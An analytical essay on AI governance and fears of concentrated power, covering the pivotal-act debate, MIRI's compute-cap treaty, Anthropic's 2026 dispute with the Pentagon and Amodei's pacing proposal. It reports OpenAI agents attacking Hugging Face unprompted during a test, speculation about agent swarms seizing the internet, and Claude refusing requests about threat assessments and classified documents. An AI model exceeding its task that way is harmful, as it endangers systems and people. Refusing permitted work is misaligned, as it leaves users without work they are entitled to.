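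Thiel's political argument doesn't require any theology. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, by his ally Lonsdale, quotes him telling the New York Times that people who fear nuclear war, pandemics or AI tend to propose "one-world governance" as the solution. On this view, a would-be ruler could take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of Thiel's views on a forum for effective altruists, adds that people will fight over limited resources if growth stops. Because AI seems to be the only likely source of growth in the near future, it argues, societies should accept more risk from it. Thiel doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous, but he thinks people worry too little about the proposed solution.

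This worry is sensible because governments have often used emergencies to take powers they were slow to give back. But Thiel treats constant talk of catastrophe as a sign of a coming tyrant, and an honest person warning of a real catastrophe would talk the same way. Fortune (2026) objected that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel's business interests are also relevant. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist might find a use for the surveillance technology of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded.

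### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's side cites Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" more than any other academic work. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn balls that were beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs happen to need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one in a kitchen from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used one, and cities would probably not have survived.

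His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, or solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that some would cause destruction on purpose. Preventive policing would deal with the kitchen bomb, and global governance with dangers that states create, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects something suspicious.

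Bostrom's critics tend to leave out his caveats. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true, and he thought the case for such measures depended on how likely it was. He warned that they could protect despots from rebellion, and that even a surveillance system held in reserve would be dangerous. He also wrote that halting all technological development would be a catastrophe in itself, so Thiel was wrong to say that Bostrom wants to stop science.

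Thiel was closer to the truth about world government. In a Hoover Institution interview, reproduced in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, the interviewer read out a passage in which Bostrom calls for "effective global governance", and Bostrom's paper does give reasons to want it. His conditions do not solve one problem with his remedy. A government would have to build the surveillance before anyone knew whether a black ball existed, and a later government could use it against its opponents even if no black ball ever appeared.

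### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that itself once hoped to build a safe superintelligence, an AI much better than people at all mental work. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that whoever first builds a powerful and safe AI would have to use it to stop everyone else.

He reasoned that because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, five other developers would be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one could. An agreement among the biggest developers would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Nor would it help for one developer to keep its own AI too weak to do harm, because a less careful competitor would soon build a stronger one. He concluded that the first group to succeed must perform a "pivotal act", something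 big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. He also argued that the act could not be a gentle one, since an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop the others.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the chips that companies use to train AI. He wrote that he does not advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He said that all the pivotal acts he knew of were politically unacceptable, and that he had picked an example he could disown. Readers therefore cannot tell what he would want a successful group to do, which is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect a plot.

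The accelerationists' description fits the pivotal act well. A private group would destroy other people's property in every country without asking anyone, and then have to keep them from rebuilding. A commenter on another post about the idea pointed out that every government on Earth would treat such a group as an enemy, so its AI would need to be able to defeat their armies, and the group would in effect become a world government. Other defenders suggested that propaganda or very fast digital copies of the best human thinkers might work with less destruction, but either would still leave a few people deciding for everyone else.

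Still, Yudkowsky was describing what he thought survival would require, and he expected the attempt to fail because nobody knows how to make an AI that powerful safe. No accuser has shown that any group has prepared a pivotal act.

### Bombing data centres to enforce a ban

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in TIME that the six-month pause it proposed was far too short. He wanted governments to agree to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, including those run by their own militaries. They would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

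Readers accused him of advocating violence, and some said he had called for nuclear strikes. Over the next two days he replied that he had meant the risk of nuclear retaliation by the country under attack, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. The article supports him, but it also ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so the alarm was understandable. He added that lawful force by governments differs from violence by individuals, and said he had been frank about force because every law and treaty ultimately depends on it.

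The distinction between lawful and unlawful force is sound, but attacking a country that never signed the treaty may be unlawful. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of the unfinished Osirak reactor in Iraq as a precedent. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned that raid, so the example shows that states sometimes carry out such attacks but doesn't establish that they are entitled to. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

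### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI researchers have since turned the idea into a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A separate, earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

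Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly four and five times the 10^24 limit. People could still use models that already exist. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Member countries would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research.

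The research ban limits how far surveillance has to spread, though it may look like the most oppressive part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 today after about two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so those would reach the same point one or two years later. Without the research ban, inspectors would have to watch people's homes within about five years to keep the same control. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable. They can avoid something like Haldar's police state only by restricting scientists, and he could fairly reply that this restriction is bad enough.

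An Executive Council would hold most of the power. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. A technical body would run inspections and update the limits. Its director could change important limits in an emergency for up to thirty days before needing the council's approval. There would be a review every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use those months to make sure it lost the means to build superintelligence.

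The draft sets conditions on the use of force that the Time article did not. Members would need credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, and they would have to try other means first except in an emergency. They would also have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to bystanders and stop when the dangerous work stopped. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. But the council's two members would be among the countries most likely to attack, and because its decisions would have to be unanimous, either could presumably block a finding against itself.

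| Proposal | Who would have the authority? | How open is it? | Who gains? | Who could check or undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's policing and global governance | Governments, if their citizens and other states agreed | He published the argument and its dangers | Everyone if the danger is real, and whoever runs the system even if it isn't | Very few people, once rulers could watch their opponents |
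| A pivotal act | Nobody | Yudkowsky published the idea but disowned his only example | Everyone if it prevents extinction, and above all the group that acts | Nobody |
| Yudkowsky's ban of 2023 | States on their own territory, with a doubtful right to bomb outsiders | He stated the threat of force openly | Everyone if he is right about AI, and the strongest military powers in any case | Member governments, though nobody could undo a nuclear war |
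| MIRI's draft agreement | States that join, with the same doubt about outsiders | The text is public, but details of the body's tests of new AI models would be secret by default | The two council members, and experts who would staff the technical body | The United States and China through vetoes, and other members mainly by leaving |

A group with the necessary technology could carry out a pivotal act without others' consent, whereas the treaty's supporters have to persuade governments in public, and the governments can refuse. Thiel's claim about stopping science is also partly wrong, because the draft treaty allows AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Even Yudkowsky's stricter plan might have made an exception for AI that works only on biology.

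The draft would be more fairly described as two powerful states policing everybody else than as "world government", since it concerns one technology and its members keep their own armies and laws. Brazil and Nigeria would have no vote on the council at first, and an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have denied non-members AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Chinese citizens, unlike citizens of a democracy, could not vote for leaders who promised to withdraw.

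Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that the American government already inspects nuclear sites, restricts the publication of nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. The surveillance example also counts against their argument, because many Americans regard that surveillance as an abuse that secrecy made possible. The draft also doesn't specify exactly when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues mention a years-long record of solving safety problems and expert agreement that the methods work, but a government that wanted to keep its new powers could always say the evidence wasn't good enough.

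None of this is close to becoming law. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares put a preliminary draft treaty on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishing a draft treaty is persuasion, even if its contents are drastic. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they said members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, and they admitted, "We are not policy experts".

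### Critch on the harm of planning a pivotal act

People inside the movement objected to the pivotal act before most accelerationists had heard of it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch said he had heard dozens of people argue for one, at least a dozen of them seriously. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Critch argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out.

A group that means to shut down every competitor by force has to hire people who can tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. They will be bad at working with outsiders, and as the group grows they will start to distrust one another too. If the group gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressed to use it quickly, before somebody stops them. Competitors will hear of the plan from people who leave. They will then fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks,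 which is what the plan was meant to prevent.

Critch also argued that the first group to succeed need not be the one to stop the others, though he agreed that AI could cause extinction and that somebody would eventually build a dangerous one if the world let every project continue. Well before any group succeeded, a company could show its surprising new capabilities to neutral and influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. He favoured developing tools to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but thought that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

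The main reply was that governments cannot stop dangerous AI development. One commenter pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though its risks are much easier to understand than AI's and it has less money behind it. The commenter accepted that planning for one group to act alone causes problems but thought this was still many times more likely to succeed. He gave no evidence for this estimate, which seems to ignore the armies the group would have to face.

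Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggested that many institutions could reach the same result gradually. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that would shut down equipment running runaway AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control it and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring: "are we quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens?" Thiel could have raised the same objection. Yudkowsky argued that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague, and he was right that spreading a power over many institutions does not remove it. But institutions that answer to different governments can obstruct one another, a check that a single victorious company would not allow.

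Another commenter worried that Critch was making the subject shameful. If a pivotal act turned out to be necessary, years of open discussion would be better than improvising one in secret. That is a good reason to tolerate the discussion, but it does not answer Critch's objection to companies that adopt the plan.

### Ngo on a movement that gathers power

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a broader criticism that also covers people who would never consider a pivotal act. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers people who share its worries for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and model weights from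 being released.

Ngo granted that every effective group seeks power to some extent, but he thought the safety community did so more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. They also feel great urgency, expect the rest of the world to act too late, and have concentrated on winning over a fairly uniform elite. Outsiders cannot easily check whether such people want power for good reasons, because a selfish group would often do the same things.

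He argued next that societies defend themselves against anyone who seems to be gathering power, even when the stated reasons are good. His examples were criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial journalism and the rise of the accelerationists. Finally, he expected power struggles to grow as more people realised how much power AI confers. Some of those joining in would be extremely good at winning such struggles, which would make it harder for safety advocates to succeed by gaining power. He advised the movement to inform the public, help prevent concentrations of power and value competent officials over those who already agree with it. He also warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome are drawn into controlling others.

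Some readers doubted the comparison because environmental groups have also wanted to reorganise whole economies, and because Ngo had offered impressions rather than measurements. Others disliked hearing it from an employee of OpenAI, a company seeking more power than any nonprofit could hope to have. Ngo acknowledged in the essay that AI companies are strongly power-seeking and said people already expected it of them. A later reviewer thought his advice would have changed little, because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics now splits the parties. The attacks on safety groups after Jacob Coxon's resignation fit both views, since Ngo had predicted a backlash, but one might have come even if the groups had behaved more modestly.

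Ngo's argument is better at explaining why people distrust the movement than at showing that they are right to. His definition covers lawful, public campaigns as well as secret ones, so meeting it doesn't show that a campaign lacks authority or openness. The argument applies most clearly to the treaty, since people who believe they must guarantee humanity's survival will find it hard to accept any limit on the powers they ask for.

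### Whether unregulated AI would spread power

Accelerationists need to show that their policy would carry less risk of tyranny. Andreessen relies on competition to prevent it, and there is some evidence for his view. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a leader that stopped would soon lose its lead. Falling training costs and open-weight models also give many people access to abilities that only the best models had a short time ago.

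Other parts of the industry are highly concentrated even without a treaty. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving control of it to perhaps one to ten people. They give no data for that number, which refers to the people who would have the final say in a typical company. They also assume that a safe superintelligence would bring overwhelming military and economic power. Otherwise, competitors and governments could still restrain the company that built it.

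How quickly AI improves matters more than who is ahead today. If progress stays gradual, a six-month lead brings some profit and then disappears. If AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves within months, as Scher and colleagues think possible, the same lead might let the leader stop everyone else from catching up. That would be a pivotal act, and a company with no interest in safety could perform it for money or power. Unregulated development could therefore still produce the world ruler Thiel fears. Whoever wins the race would decide whether that happens, whereas under a treaty two governments would decide.

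Both dangers can be real, and there are many policies between a worldwide halt and no rules at all. Andreessen names monopolies and cartels as enemies, but when competition fails to break them up, the usual remedy is for a government to do it. Governments could also inspect the leading developers without forbidding their work. A slowdown that the companies agreed among themselves would need less state power than a treaty, though it would resemble the cartels Andreessen opposes. If the leading developer's advantage over its closest followers keeps shrinking as companies automate their research, Andreessen's trust in competition will look more reasonable. If that advantage grows, the case for public control of the leader will be much harder to dismiss.

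## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Trump administration has punished Anthropic on the theory that the company's talk of safety concealed an attempt to gain control. In February 2026 it accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the American armed forces and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of the punishment was lawful.

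### What the contract ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, relying mostly on undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version named Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

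For a long time these limits did not bother the department. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department demanded a new term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

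Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that label normally goes to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

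### Hegseth's accusation and the sanctions

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said Anthropic had cloaked itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism. He also forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and his department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

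Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, supplied the evidence for the veto charge. He wrote in a memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

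If Michael's account is accurate, the offer fits Hegseth's accusation better than the limits do. A fixed prohibition gives the supplier no role in decisions during a battle, but granting exceptions by telephone would have an executive in San Francisco deciding, during an operation, whether officers could use a tool. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, and it covered only two uses, but it was badly designed.

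Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Nobody has shown that the company tried to stop that use, and before the sanctions Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. It also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because one of the two laws requires it.

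| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 |

In its April order, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time.

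In her August ruling, which examined the facts in much more detail, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The designation before her rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage military systems. She wrote that nothing in that law allowed Hegseth to make contractors cut unrelated business ties. The government's only justification was Michael's four-page memo, and its lawyers had abandoned the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. She also noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and left the department free to choose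 another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation of a system by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". They had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law concerned its conduct, not its motives. They also excused the department's failure to follow the required procedure before acting, because they thought the failure had not affected the outcome.

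Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

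The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with its advocacy on AI safety. The timing supports this, because Anthropic had talked about safety for years without losing its clearance. Lin's explanation accounts better for the severity of the sanctions. A department that only wanted a more compliant supplier didn't need to forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office. The refusal probably started the dispute and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher, as Michael's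 memo also says.

For now both rulings stand. The department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider federal ban and the ban on unrelated business remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

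### The case for each side

Amodei accepts the government's premise that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. People can also disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare", and a contract that uses these words gives the supplier a say in what they mean. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that Lin had neglected the uncertainty this creates for the military. An officer needs to know before a mission whether a tool will work. A supplier that thinks it is protecting humanity adds to the uncertainty, because it may feel entitled to go beyond its contract.

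Anthropic argues that declining to sell something is different from commanding the would-be buyer. After the refusal, the department still had every power it held before it became a customer, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The department had also accepted the two limits before it tried to change the terms. Anthropic knew from its own testing where Claude fails, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for some use has good reason not to sell it for that use.

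The government's reply that the law already protects Americans is weaker than it sounds, because legislators wrote surveillance laws on the assumption that watching everyone would take an enormous staff. For instance, American agencies can lawfully buy some personal data without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a file on each citizen with few staff.

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the two limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and it was mainly defending the principle that suppliers should not set such limits. In November 2026 Michael gave a broader reason, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development,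 according to Freedom Bunker. Neither is one of the two limits in Lin's account, and Claude supported American operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

### When refusing becomes controlling

Whether a supplier gains control by refusing depends first on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. The department had already arranged to use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on its AI platform. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon, which shows that Anthropic could not deny the military advanced AI. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

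The government's conduct suggests that replacing Claude was harder than Hegseth claimed. He considered compelling Anthropic to supply it, which would have made little sense if other companies could easily match it, and the department gave itself six months to remove it. Officials also kept discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software, which Michael himself said had particular capabilities. Anthropic therefore had some leverage for a few months, and perhaps more in cybersecurity. It would have had far more if every leading developer had insisted on the same limits. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but their employers did not adopt its position.

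The timing of Anthropic's refusal matters because a supplier can exploit a customer who has no time to find a replacement. Anthropic refused to expand an existing agreement, and Hegseth set the deadline. It did not withdraw Claude in the middle of a war or threaten to. The word "veto" would have been much fairer if Anthropic had waited until troops depended on Claude and then announced new limits.

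The third test is technical. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The limits in the contract were therefore only promises that Anthropic depended on officials to keep.

But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a trained refusal takes effect without anyone's consent. The majority in Washington relied on this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that names the wrong judge as the majority's author, says the record describes Claude refusing requests about threat assessments and classified documents. Lin discussed a similar problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The department can test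 each new model before using it. Tests might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, so the government's worry is reasonable, but it applies to any supplier's model. Thorough testing and a second supplier are better responses to that worry than punishing a company that said openly what it would not do.

### The four questions put to both parties

Anthropic was entitled to refuse a new contract term, and the department was entitled to stop buying Claude. The department can also bar its contractors from using Claude in their military work, unless the full D.C. Circuit decides otherwise. Lin ruled that the department had no authority to order a boycott of Anthropic.

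Anthropic argued for its limits in public but discussed its offer about real-time exceptions in private talks. Hegseth was just as open about his demand, but he announced the punishment on social media before his department had made the findings the law requires. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued.

Anthropic feared that its refusal would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The refusal may also have won it admirers among customers and recruits, and it suited the company's politics, since Anthropic gave money in the same month to a group that supports AI rules. The sanctions did not ruin Anthropic, which listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. OpenAI gained a customer from the dispute. The sanctions also served as a warning to other suppliers, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

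Voters can't remove Amodei, but customers can stop using Anthropic, as the Pentagon did. The Pentagon answers to Congress and the courts, which have at least partly restrained it in this dispute. Those checks work less well for secret surveillance, because judges and voters can't object to what they don't know about. This is the best reason to want some check besides the Pentagon's own judgement, but a private contract is a weak one when the company can't see whether its customer complies. Congress could write both limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

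## The 2026 proposal that leading companies slow down together

On 12 September 2026, while judges were still considering Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking all companies building advanced AI to slow down together, with help from the American government. Critics called this a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to sell less or charge more so that none of them has to compete. This accusation is easier to test than most, because American law has long forbidden such agreements and anyone can work out roughly how a slowdown would affect the companies in the lead.

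### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

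*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, objected that Amodei did not explain how he had reached this forecast and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Both points are fair, but the case for caution doesn't depend on the exact number of months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not want anyone to stop training models, and he thought progress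 would "still seem fast".

Before Amodei made his proposal, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking governments to help develop the means to pace automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who head Anthropic's main competitors, endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk made no commitment and wrote only "Dario is right".

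The second step caused most of the trouble. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted officials to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least make them possible, and asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law to cover certain conversations about safety.

### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, first replied that companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He later wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

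His first reply is correct about the law, because any company may delay its own product. But a company that delays alone loses customers to its competitors, and if they carry on, the danger Amodei described remains. Safety advocates want an agreement because it removes each company's fear of being overtaken. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors for the same reason, since that fear makes companies improve their products and keep prices down.

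The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. A plain promise among competitors to slow the development of their models could count as a limit on output, and the firm doubts that any safety justification would then save it. An agreement to share safety research while each company sets its own schedule would be much easier to defend.

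The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers could not overrule that decision on the grounds that competition was unsafe.

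Amodei was therefore asking for something he could not lawfully arrange himself. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause earlier in the year, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Asking publicly for an exception is lobbying, and nobody has shown that the companies reached an agreement without one.

A reliable antitrust exception would need an act of Congress, because a Justice Department promise not to sue would not stop a state or an injured competitor from suing. Existing law gives joint research projects some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial. Congress would also have to say which subjects the companies could discuss, and exclude prices, customers and wages. Officials should attend the discussions and keep records, smaller developers should have a way to object, and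 the exception should expire unless Congress renews it.

These conditions matter because a broad exception has been misused before. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares the proposal to a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted the government to help trade associations keep prices up. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration of 1933, which let industries write their own codes of competition. Many industries used the codes to protect established firms, and the Supreme Court ended the scheme in 1935.

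Officials and competitors were wary of Amodei's version too. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April, months before the essay, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted a strong American AI industry but not unlawful collaboration. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that in September, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the waiver request "a ruse".

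The companies would not need an antitrust waiver if Congress set the pace of AI development by law. Such a law would not be an agreement among competitors, and they may lobby for it together. Amodei had already written in September that regulation covering all the leading American companies would be the most effective method. So Sacks was right that nobody needs to suspend antitrust law, but the obvious alternative is regulation, which he also opposes.

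### What happens to a four-month lead

A cartel is worth joining only if outsiders can't take its customers. The most important outsiders in AI are developers of open-weight models. These models trail the best closed models by about four months, according to a column by Erick Erickson in Townhall. If the leading companies stopped completely and the open-weight developers continued at the same pace, the open-weight models would catch up after four months and be two months ahead after six.

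A slowdown takes longer to have this effect. If the leaders work at half their usual pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after eight months. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If the leaders took three years to make what would normally be two years' progress, followers working at full pace would catch up after 12 months.

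| What the leaders do | What the followers do | What happens to the four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Continue at full pace | It disappears after four months |
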